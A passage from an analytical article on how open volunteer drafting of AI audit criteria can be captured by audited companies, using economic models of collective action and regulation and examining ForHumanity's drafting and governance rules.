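# Open volunteer drafting of AI audit criteria and its vulnerability to capture

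## Who writes the criteria an AI audit is judged against

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against written requirements called audit criteria. One way to produce these criteria is open volunteer drafting, in which anyone may take part and the body running the process does not pay most contributors. The main example in AI is the charity ForHumanity, whose volunteers write audit rules. Other criteria come from consensus standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees seek general agreement and then usually vote, or from AI developers, who write their own safety frameworks. An auditor can report only on what the criteria cover, so the people who write them decide much of the result before the audit begins.

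### From criterion to certificate

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a paper by practitioners who had audited hiring tools under a New York City law, takes financial auditing as its model. It defines audit criteria as a set of verifiable or observable conditions, all of which a system must meet to comply with a law or standard. The criteria must be worded so that an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence available during the audit. The paper defines the audit as an evaluation of the system against those criteria by someone independent of the company. An independent auditor either has no contract with the company or, if the company pays the fee, as is normal in finance, works under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

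Certification and accreditation often follow. In certification, a body issues a certificate stating that the system or organisation met the criteria. In accreditation, a separate authority examines the certifying body or audit firm and vouches for its competence and impartiality. Accreditation does not normally assess the criteria, although some laws, including EU data protection law, also require a regulator to approve them. AI assurance is the broader term for all this work, which involves checking claims about an AI system or its developer and reporting the result to people who rely on it.

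An invented example shows how much hangs on the wording. Suppose an employer uses software to shortlist job applicants. Over a year 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's rate, 21%, is 70% of the men's. Here are two criteria that somebody might write for such a system:

- **Strict:** "Over the past twelve months, each group's shortlisting rate was at least 80% of the rate of the most successful group."
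- **Loose:** "The employer has tested the system for bias and keeps a written record of the result."

The system fails the strict criterion because 70% is below 80%. It passes the loose one as long as the employer ran a test and kept a record of the 70% result. The software and the auditor's honesty are the same in both cases. If the system is then certified, an applicant who reads the certificate probably won't see which criterion was used, and accreditation will confirm only that a competent auditor checked for the record.

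The loose criterion meets the demand for an unambiguous opinion, because any two auditors would agree on whether the record exists. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, lists five qualities of suitable criteria, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* repeats: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The loose wording does well on reliability and understandability but badly on relevance, so it is easy to audit but has little value for applicants, who care about the shortlist and not the paperwork.

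### Who joins, who decides, who pays and who owns the text

In simplified form, the ways of writing criteria differ as follows.

| | Open volunteers | Consensus standards body | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone | Experts whom member organisations or national bodies send | Staff, and outsiders whom the company invites |
| Who decides | Participants by agreement, or a board or editor at the end | Committees seeking general agreement, then usually a formal vote | Executives or the company's board |
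| Who pays | Volunteers give their time; donations or fees cover the rest | Employers pay for experts' time; membership fees and sales of standards support the body | The company |
| Who owns the text | The body that runs the process | The standards body, which often sells copies | The company, which can amend it |

Real organisations mix these features. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lets anyone take part, but many of its regular contributors work on company time. JTC 21, the joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU AI Act, runs by consensus but works at the request of the European Commission. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, a 2026 California law asks a state agency to convene stakeholder groups that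 will set standards for AI auditors, and a companion law bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on both measures. It is therefore hard to tell from a process's label who controls it. It is more useful to ask the table's four questions about each body, and again at each stage of drafting, since a process that is wide open to comments can still be closed when decisions are made.

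### Capture, free-riding and quality drift

Capture is the steady steering of criteria towards the interests of the companies that will be audited and away from the criteria's purpose. Both parts of the definition matter, because a change can benefit a company and still improve the criteria. For example, a software vendor's statistician might object that the strict hiring criterion misfires on small groups. If the highest shortlisting rate is 30%, every other group must reach 24%. In a group of twelve applicants, shortlisting three gives 25%, a pass, and shortlisting two gives about 17%, a fail, so a single decision determines the result. The statistician proposes applying the rule only to groups above some modest size. The vendor gains from that change, but the criterion also gets better at detecting unfairness. This is legitimate expertise, and a process that excluded it would produce worse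 criteria. Capture would be a series of changes like exempting every group smaller than 5,000, which would stop the criterion from applying to the employer in the example at all.

Evidence of capture would be a series of revisions that weaken what companies must do, that trace back to proposals from those companies, and that passed without a reason connected to the purpose of the criteria or over unanswered objections. One such revision could be an accident, which is why the definition says "steady". Headcounts measure only the opportunity for capture. Company employees might fill eight of ten seats and leave the 80% rule intact, or one employee who controls the draft might remove it while everyone else is busy. Capture is hardest to observe when nobody proposes a requirement because everyone in the room knows it would fail, since drafting records will not show it.

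Auditors can also be captured. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who by his own count has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors who get a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks will find it difficult to criticise the company. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Protecting the criteria from capture would not protect the auditors, or vice versa.

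Free-riding is benefiting from shared criteria without contributing time or money to writing, checking and updating them. An audit firm is free-riding if it sells audits against volunteers' criteria and never sends anyone to help revise them. Strictly speaking, every job applicant whom the criteria protect is free-riding too. Copying a text costs nothing, so free-riding does harm only when users leave the work to others and it goes undone. Comparing the organisations that use the criteria with those that give time or money would reveal free-riding. Showing that it had damaged the criteria would also require signs of neglect, such as known errors that stay in the text for years or comments that nobody has time to answer.

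Quality drift is the gradual loss of accuracy, clarity, coverage or strictness as criteria are revised, multiplied or left to age. It can happen even when the wording stays the same. For example, a criterion written for software that ranks CVs may miss most of what matters once the employer moves to software that conducts interviews. Proving drift requires a comparison over time, because a single bad version shows only that quality is low. One could apply successive versions of the criteria to the same test system and see whether the verdicts get more lenient, or give each version to several auditors and see whether they agree less on later ones. Drift and capture can look alike in a single revision, since both may weaken a requirement, but drift need not benefit anyone. Mistakes with no consistent direction suggest drift. If they keep favouring the audited companies, there is reason to look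 more closely at who proposed them.

### Audits are arriving before the criteria

These distinctions began to matter in practice in 2026, when Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the audit requirement applies to developers of very large models whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), and must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish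 a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to commission the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The same Act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, the framework describes the thresholds the developer uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about that risk. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Law firms differ slightly on the scope of the audit. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's obligations under the Act and its internal controls, whereas DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frameworks. On either reading, the developer's own framework seems bound to become part of the audit criteria.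 This is an inference from the law firms' summaries, and regulators could still push developers towards stricter wording. But a developer that sets itself a loose threshold will find it easier to comply.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, tries to deal with this by separating two jobs. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the bill, an outside auditor would certify that a company follows its published framework, and a licensed verification organisation would judge whether the framework is adequate. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors, says a federal official could license these organisations to assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, though someone would still have to define "acceptable".

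The federal government's own arrangement is looser. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary, and the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the firms facing the assessments will write many of the criteria.

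In early December the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) accepted two deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is odd because a company can meet both and still hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls under review.

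Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord also does not define who qualifies to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from rules favouring accredited assessors. That interest is a reason for care with the proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications for assessors, but it does not make the description of the gap wrong. Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no such definitions either.

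Better-qualified auditors would still lack agreed methods. Krywko reported in September that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge and says it is difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has hardly begun to develop them. Britain is also working on the AI audit market. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported in June that the government had set up the consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to build trust in AI and encourage its adoption.

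### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on volunteer drafting is scattered, and little of it concerns volunteers writing criteria for AI. The best evidence would come from giving the same drafting task to volunteers, a standards committee and a company, then auditing the same systems against all three texts.

The closest evidence comes from tests of finished criteria. Regulators sometimes review a draft before approving it, and researchers can check how companies behave once a rule is in force. These tests help assess the text or its effects, but they seldom show which feature of the drafting process produced the result. ForHumanity's rulebook is direct evidence of who holds which powers in a volunteer process for drafting AI audit criteria, though not of how people use them.

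A finding of capture or drift requires comparing the actual wording before and after a change, and AI companies' revision records make this possible. These records are direct evidence about frameworks written by companies, but only a benchmark for volunteer drafting. Evidence on the European standards committees comes from participation counts, interviews and an official inquiry. It also concerns AI, but the committees work by consensus, and a count of seats shows only the opportunity for capture.

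Case histories of pressure on standards bodies, most of them from outside AI, can show that a particular tactic has worked at least once. They can't show how often it works, because people write up scandals but not uneventful years. Statistical studies can measure frequency because they cover many documents or contributors, but they study internet standards, wikis and open-source software. Applying their results to AI audit criteria is an inference, and it is risky where money is at stake. A weak audit criterion might save someone the cost of rebuilding a product, which an error in an encyclopaedia rarely does. Economic theory is the least direct evidence. It predicts who has a reason to turn up, pay or stay away, but the other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether they do.

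## What theory predicts about open volunteer drafting

Economists have several models of who contributes to a shared good and who gets to steer it. They didn't build these models for AI audit criteria, so every application to volunteer drafting below is an inference. But the models' assumptions are explicit, which makes it easier to see where they might be wrong.

### Who turns up

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of rational, self-interested people mostly won't act on a common interest. His dictionary entry on the theory, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. The incentive also shrinks as the group grows, because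 each member of a group of ten identical members receives a tenth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group, and each member of a group of a million receives a millionth.

In an invented example, a volunteer body is choosing between a strict and a loose version of one clause in its audit criteria. The strict version is worth $50 to each of the 100,000 people the audited system affects, or $5 million in total. The loose version saves the system's developer $3 million, so the strict version is better by $2 million overall.

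Suppose the developer employs two full-time delegates for a year at $250,000 each. If they raise the chance of the loose clause by 20 percentage points, their work is worth $600,000 to the developer, $100,000 more than they cost. An affected person might spend an evening reading the draft and sending a comment. Even if the comment raised the chance of the strict clause by a whole percentage point, an unusually large effect for one evening's work, it would be worth 50 cents to that person.

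The 100,000 people could each contribute $5 to hire delegates of their own. If those delegates cancelled out the developer's 20 points, every contributor would get $10 of expected benefit for $5, but anyone who didn't contribute would get the same $10.

In general, someone attends when their own stake, multiplied by how much they can change the odds, exceeds the cost of attending. Their side's total stake doesn't enter the calculation, so attendance can change even when the totals stay the same. If a single insurer stood to gain the whole $5 million, it could afford to outspend the developer. If 3,000 small developers shared the $3 million saving, each would have $1,000 at stake and none would send a full-time delegate.

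Olson also described an "exploitation of the great by the small", in which the member who most wants a shared good provides it and the others benefit without contributing. This pattern is familiar in standards bodies. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) cites research on an Ethernet standard in which only 71 of the 245 firms implementing the standard took part in the technical committee's meetings. Simcoe notes that one solution is to rely on large firms, because they capture more of the benefit. This is a problem for audit criteria because the large firms willing to pay for the drafting may be the ones facing the audit.

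The weak point in applying Olson's theory here is that drafting needs only dozens of the 100,000 people affected. If one in 5,000 is stubborn or public-spirited enough to attend unpaid, there would be 20 volunteers and two delegates from the developer. At two hours a week each, the volunteers would put in about 2,000 hours a year, compared with perhaps 3,500 from the delegates. So the theory may predict who has time to read every draft better than it predicts whether volunteers come at all. *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* (Congleton, 2015) makes the related point that politics, technology and culture also affect which groups manage to organise.

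### When criteria become worth capturing

George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for its benefit. Industries want things that only the state can compel, such as keeping new rivals out. The losers are numerous and each loses little, so finding out about the policy and fighting it isn't worth their effort. Politicians who refuse an industry make a determined enemy and earn little gratitude from anyone else. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have come to identify it with that idea.

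Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farms owned more trucks, where railways ran longer hauls (on which trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were better. The results for farms and railways fit his theory, but states that only wanted to protect their highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. When he examined the licensing of 11 occupations, only nine of 22 estimated effects were statistically significant. All nine were in the direction his theory predicted, but he conceded that the results were "not robust". Stigler "overclaims", according to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket.

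The theory also concerns the state's power to coerce, which a charity doesn't have. A developer has little reason to capture criteria that it can ignore. That changes once a law or a large customer demands a certificate, so Stigler's reasoning suggests that industry interest in a volunteer body will jump at that point. Governments are already handing over decisions of this kind. According to Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to technical standard-setting organisations, although many of the choices involved concern values and not engineering. They call the result a "democratic deficit". (Clark works at Anthropic. Their own remedy is a market of private regulators, which governments would license and hold to set outcomes.)

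An open drafting group may even be easier to steer than a legislature. Stigler considered it a handicap of politics that uninformed and uninterested people can vote. But letting them vote gives the 100,000 people in the example 100,000 votes, while in a drafting group they are represented only by whoever shows up.

Stigler expected organised opponents to slow an industry's efforts to get the regulation it wanted. Livestock farmers, for instance, were a well-defined group of customers for vets, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. For AI criteria, the equivalent opponents might be insurers, trade unions or companies that buy AI systems. He also thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. A large developer might therefore support a demanding clause that protects nobody but that smaller rivals can't afford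 to meet. A check for capture that looked only for loosened requirements would miss such a clause.

### Will anyone point out the flaw?

Attendance achieves little if everyone present leaves the work to somebody else. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game. In a drafting version, *n* reviewers all notice that a clause is flawed. If at least one of them says so, the body fixes the clause and every reviewer gains a benefit *b*; otherwise they all gain nothing. Anyone who speaks up loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. This loss might be the time spent writing up the problem or an awkward conversation with the person who drafted the clause.

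A reviewer who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one who stays silent gets *b* if anyone else speaks and nothing otherwise. If each reviewer stays silent with probability *q*, silence yields *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, speaking and silence must have the same average payoff, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. This gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that nobody speaks is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

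The opposing "many eyes" argument, familiar from open-source software, holds that the more people look at a text, the more likely someone is to catch the error. In its simplest version, each reviewer has the same chance *p* of reporting the flaw, however many others there are. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls towards zero as the number of reviewers *n* grows. The table compares the two models for a cost that is a fifth of the benefit and a *p* of 5%.

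| Reviewers | Diekmann: each stays silent | Diekmann: nobody speaks | "Many eyes": nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 90% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 60% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% | 0.6% |

In Diekmann's game, adding reviewers makes it more likely that no one speaks up. The average number who speak up stays at about 1.6 whether the group has two members or a hundred.

The models' predictions differ because Diekmann's reviewers know how many others there are and rely on them, while reviewers in the "many eyes" version ignore each other. Diekmann also assumes that everyone has already seen the flaw, whereas the "many eyes" argument is mostly about finding it. If only one reviewer in a hundred can recognise a statistical error in a clause, a larger group helps. An expert who knows that nobody else will notice the error also has good reason to report it, since *b* − *c* is greater than zero.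 Neither model covers what happens after the report, when an editor has to act on it, possibly over the objections of someone who wants the flaw kept.

Laboratory results support the "many eyes" view that larger groups are more likely to have a volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play the game once for real money. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. In groups of about a hundred, the equilibrium formula implies that fewer than 1% should volunteer, but 21% did at the lower cost and 18% at the higher. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Repetition doesn't seem to remove the effect. In an earlier 20-round experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups,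 but those groups were still more likely to have a volunteer.

A small change in assumptions can also change the theory's prediction. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that people dislike not knowing the odds, and finds that the chance of having a volunteer then reaches one in larger groups.

Still, a single choice about spending a few euros is very different from drafting. Reporting a flawed clause can take hours, and a reviewer who works for the developer could have much more to lose. The experiment also showed duplicated effort, since about 22 people in the largest low-cost group paid for something that one could have provided. A drafting body in the same position would receive about 22 comments on one clause, and a volunteer would have to read them all. Making one named person responsible for each clause would reduce both unreported flaws and duplicate comments.

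### Winning by waiting

If someone does object, the outcome under a consensus rule may depend on who can hold out longest. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so a determined objector can stall a text. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition. Two parties each propose a standard, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. They can't compromise or pay each other. The process ends when one gives in. Both then benefit in proportion to the quality of the winning proposal, but the winner gets the larger share.

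In this model, the better proposal wins because a party with a good proposal has more to gain from holding out. But holding out delays agreement, and the delay grows with vested interest, meaning the gap between the winner's share and the loser's. For example, if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the weaker proposal scores 0.5, the model's formula implies that waiting destroys 25% of the agreement's value when the winner gets twice as much as the loser, and 68% when the winner gets five times as much.

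Audit criteria may violate one of the model's main assumptions, that both parties prefer either standard to having none. A developer that faces no audit until the text is finished may prefer to have no text. If the strict clause would cost it $3 million a year, every month without agreement saves it $250,000, and it has no reason ever to concede. Farrell and Simcoe don't model this case, but they acknowledge that factors other than quality could affect willingness to wait, and that the process may favour large firms. Volunteers attend each extra meeting in their own evenings, while delegates are paid to be there.

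Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve outcomes, even if it knows nothing about the proposals and picks at random. A drafting body could give that power to a chair or a board, but the developer would then need to win over only the chair or board instead of outlasting everyone else. Rough consensus can also limit blocking, because the group must answer an objection but need not satisfy the objector. Even so, research on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which uses rough consensus, has linked vested interest to slower decisions.

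### Taking the proposal elsewhere

A developer that loses the argument can also leave. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse the choice in three stages. A sponsor, such as the owner of a technology, picks a certifier. The certifier studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse a proposal, but its endorsement persuades more people.

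Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model with users who can see some of a proposal's strengths but not all of its quality. The certifier learns the hidden part. Suppose, for illustration, that hidden quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that users will adopt a proposal if those its certifier approves average at least 7. A certifier that approves everything above 4 meets that standard, because its approvals average 7, but one that approves everything above 2 falls short with an average of 6. The sponsor therefore goes to the first certifier, the most lenient one that users still believe, and users adopt a proposal scoring 5 because better proposals raise the average.

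If the proposal looks weaker to begin with, users might insist on an average of 8, and the sponsor would need a certifier with a cut-off of 6. So sponsors of weak proposals have to go to strict bodies and make more concessions, while sponsors of strong ones can go to friendly bodies. Chiao and colleagues checked this against the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies and found that bodies friendlier to sponsors did demand weaker concessions, such as less generous patent licensing.

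All of this depends on users who know how strict each certifier is and can refuse a weak certificate. Job applicants can do neither when an employer screens them with certified software. The employer can do both, but it may want only proof that it has obeyed the law. If the law accepts every certificate equally, nothing in the model deters the sponsor from choosing a certifier with a cut-off of zero. Volunteers could then resist all pressure on their own text and still have nobody use it.

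### What a community can do for itself, and what its members earn

Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying shared resources that, by Olson's logic, should have collapsed. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), reports that simply letting people talk to each other reduced overharvesting in experiments, contrary to the predictions of game theory. Field studies of forests and of irrigation systems in Nepal also challenged the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. A summary of the lecture lists features that lasting institutions shared, including clear boundaries around who counts as a user, a say for users in changing the rules, monitoring by accountable insiders, and graduated sanctions, which start mild and increase with repeated offences.

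A drafting body could copy some of this. It could log who proposed each change, warn a participant who hides an employer's interest, and suspend one who does it again. But criteria don't wear out with use, unlike a lake that fishers can protect by keeping a cheat off it. Simcoe, who adapted Ostrom's framework to standards bodies, explains that excluding a user from a shared technology makes it less valuable to everyone else. Most certification programmes therefore punish misuse by withholding a logo, which works best where customers value the brand. A process that anyone may join also has no clear boundary, almost by definition. And people affected by an AI system may never learn that it exists, so they are unlikely to help change the rules.

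Another reply to Olson is that volunteers get something for themselves. Olson called such rewards selective incentives, because only contributors receive them, and noted that professional associations offer members certification and referrals. In his "by-product theory", as Econlib describes it, a group sells something to its members and lobbies with the profits. Someone who helps write audit criteria may gain a reputation and learn the text before competitors do. Either advantage can lead to paid work advising companies on how to pass audits. These benefits could be enough to explain why people draft without pay.

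However, this income gives volunteers an interest of their own in a longer, more complex list of criteria. Suppose a consultant charges $150 an hour and spends two hours per criterion preparing a client for an audit. With 50 criteria, each client pays $15,000, and 20 clients bring in $300,000. If the list grows to 100 criteria and all the clients stay, income doubles. A volunteer who earns a living this way can honestly find many reasons to add criteria and few to delete them. The volunteer also benefits from complex wording, because clients can read a simple text without a consultant.

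Demand limits this as long as the criteria are voluntary. If the longer list drives away 12 of the 20 clients, income falls to $240,000. A legal requirement to comply would weaken that limit. Developers would generally prefer fewer and looser requirements than consultants would, but some clauses can suit both. For example, if a clause asks only for a written record of a bias test, the developer passes whatever the result, and the consultant bills for the record.

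### Predictions to test

- When a law or a major buyer starts to require a set of criteria, the share of drafting hours from people whom affected companies pay will rise, even if the number of people at risk stays the same.
- Members of the affected public will take part mainly through organisations with another source of income, such as unions or insurers.
- If Diekmann is right, adding reviewers won't make a body faster at correcting errors that many reviewers have already noticed, but naming one person for each clause will. The "many eyes" argument implies that adding reviewers is enough.
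- The clauses that would cost a participant most will take longest to settle, particularly where that participant faces no audit in the meantime and nobody can overrule an objection.
- Developers will move to easier schemes where regulators and buyers treat all certificates alike, and much less where they don't.
- Criteria will grow longer and drafters will rarely delete any, most of all where the drafters sell advice on compliance.

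## How ForHumanity's volunteers write audit rules

ForHumanity is a US charity founded in 2016, with a French sister association. It wants governments to make independent audits of AI systems mandatory. Its published rules cover every stage from a volunteer's first comment to the fee an audit firm pays, so anyone can check whether they guard against the problems that economic theory predicts.

### From a volunteer's comment to a licensed rule

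ForHumanity's certification scheme for UK data protection law includes a rule about suppliers. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a vendor's software. Under that law, the employer is the "controller" of the applicants' data because it decides how to use the data, and the vendor is the "processor" because it handles the data for the employer. The rule requires the employer to document that the vendor's AI component has its own certificate. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) reproduces the rule and lists three certificates that satisfy it. The vendor needs one kind if it built the component using personal data from people in the UK, another if it used no such data, and a third if it built the component with or for the employer.

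A rule like this starts in a working group. ForHumanity says its data protection volunteers have been drafting since August 2020. New members join the Slack channels of the projects that interest them, and ForHumanity tells them that suggesting "an edit for just one definition" makes a difference.

The main description of the process is ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*. Anyone who joins can comment word by word on any draft rule, definition or explanatory note, and can propose new rules. The comments are public, and contributors may seek support for their proposals. ForHumanity considers all suggestions and makes changes "on an as-needed basis" until the audit is "locked", presumably when the wording stops changing. The description gives no criteria for accepting a suggestion. Under rough consensus, by comparison, a group must answer objections on their merits.

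ForHumanity's board has the final vote on audit standards, which it holds every quarter, according to the organization's *Authored work acceptable use standards*. The founder, Ryan Carrier, had planned this from early on. *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (Carrier, 2019) also proposed that a staff member for each subject area put every rule to the community, track dissent and show it to the board. The current description mentions neither these staff nor a record of dissent.

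ForHumanity then seeks a regulator's approval where the law provides for it. For the supplier rule, the regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection in the UK. Once a regulator has approved a set of criteria, ForHumanity can propose changes, but the regulator decides on them. If no regulator has approved the set, ForHumanity announces the date of a change itself, and certified companies have until their next annual audit to comply. Audit firms and consultants that want to charge clients for work based on the criteria must buy a licence.

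Audit firms and audited companies may appeal directly to ForHumanity's executive team if they believe a finished criterion needs amending or suspending, a route that most contributors don't have. The executive director answers every appeal and may convene a small committee of senior volunteers, called Fellows. They consider what is best for humanity and what helps the audited company and the audit firm reduce their risks. Nobody with a conflict of interest may take part. A successful appeal lasts for a year, and ForHumanity can extend it. The manual gives job applicants no equivalent appeal, although any of them could join and comment.

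### Why every rule is pass or fail

ForHumanity wants every rule to be binary, so that a company either complies or doesn't, and no auditor may certify partial compliance. It reasons that ambiguous criteria push auditors to presume non-compliance to be safe. Carrier planned to break issues with no clear answer into binary parts or simply require disclosure, since an auditor can always check whether a company has disclosed something.

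Each rule also has a level that determines how hard the rule is to pass. The supplier rule is a requirement, which ForHumanity calls a SHALL, so an employer whose vendor has no certificate fails, however good the software is. If volunteers changed the rule to a SHOULD, the employer could pass by recording that it accepted the risk of an uncertified vendor and why it found that risk tolerable. If they changed it to a MAY, the employer would only have to document its choice and the pros and cons.

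All three versions are binary, but the SHOULD and MAY versions let the employer pass on paperwork alone, much like the loose hiring criterion that required only a record of a bias test. Somebody could therefore weaken the criteria a lot by changing one word, though the change would be easy to find by comparing versions of the document. ForHumanity doesn't always use all three levels. Its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), which covers buying AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems, has only SHALL and SHOULD.

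A rule qualifies as a SHALL only if it is feasible and either legally required or essential for protecting people. ForHumanity invites industry to help ensure that companies can follow the rules. This is sensible, since a vendor may know that a proposed test can't work. But a vendor that merely finds the test expensive can also claim that it can't work, and an outsider will often struggle to tell whether that is true.

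Binary wording can also let the audited company set the standard. The 2026 guidance defines "adverse impact" as a selection rate below a fairness threshold, "e.g., 70%, 80%, 90%". The audited organisation's own Ethics Committee sets this threshold. In the earlier hiring example, the women's shortlisting rate was 70% of the men's. If the threshold applies to that ratio, a committee that chose 80% would find adverse impact and one that chose 70% would not. The auditor could give a clear yes or no in either case. Under the 2023 manual, a single senior officer can stand in for the committee, as long as the certification report records the added risk.

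Auditors mostly examine documents. The guidance lists eight types of evidence, and seven are records such as contracts, logs and procedure manuals. The eighth, "physical testing", covers interviews, inspections and technical tests. An auditor may replace the specified type with one that gives more assurance, but not with one that gives less.

### Who can decide what

| | How people get the role | Main powers |
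|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Anyone may join | Comment on any wording and propose rules |
| Fellows | By showing "extraordinary commitment" | Manage contributors and the review of criteria; elect most directors |
| Board | Fellows elect the majority from their own ranks | Votes on audit standards every quarter; can exclude people |
| Executive director | Carrier, the founder, holds the post | Answers appeals against criteria; can exclude people |

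Contributors can give their views but cannot vote, although Carrier told readers in 2019 that their votes would "count just as much as everyone else's". The Fellows have the most influence in the long run because they supervise the criteria and choose most of the people who approve them.

How someone becomes a Fellow is unclear. ForHumanity says an "extraordinary commitment to advancing the mission" distinguishes Fellows, but doesn't say who judges it. If the board or the executive director picks the Fellows, the people in charge choose their own electorate, and if existing Fellows do, the group chooses its own new members.

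Young volunteer organisations often leave their procedures unwritten. The Python Software Foundation, which is behind the Python programming language and also relies on volunteers, received several nominations for Fellows over the years but had no procedure for handling them until it changed its bylaws (Python Software Foundation, 2017). The new bylaws let any member nominate a Fellow and let the board set up a group to evaluate nominations. The foundation doesn't write audit criteria, but a volunteer body that does could easily copy this procedure.

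The power to exclude people is clearer, though two published versions differ. Under ForHumanity's *Code of Conduct*, either the executive director or the board can exclude anyone, with appeal to the other. The description of the audit process gives the executive director sole discretion, subject to appeal to the executive director, the board or both. It also requires one warning, whereas the code allows immediate exclusion for serious breaches. The grounds include slurs, mocking other people, failing to deliver promised work on time and "failure to yield" to other participants. Because the executive director consults the board on immediate exclusions, board members who hear an appeal may have already given their opinion on the case.

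ForHumanity's rules on conflicts of interest apply after the drafting. Auditors have their own code, Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*. Licensed firms may not audit and advise the same client within 12 months, and people who consider appeals must be free of conflicts. The code of conduct for contributors and Fellows doesn't mention employers, conflicts of interest or a limit on members from one company, nor do the description of the process and the page on Fellows.

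ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026) nevertheless describes the charity's criteria as "considerate of corporate wisdom, but impervious to corporate dilution". None of the published drafting rules would guarantee that, but bylaws or internal policies could. A missing rule is also not evidence that a company has captured anything.

### How many of the members draft

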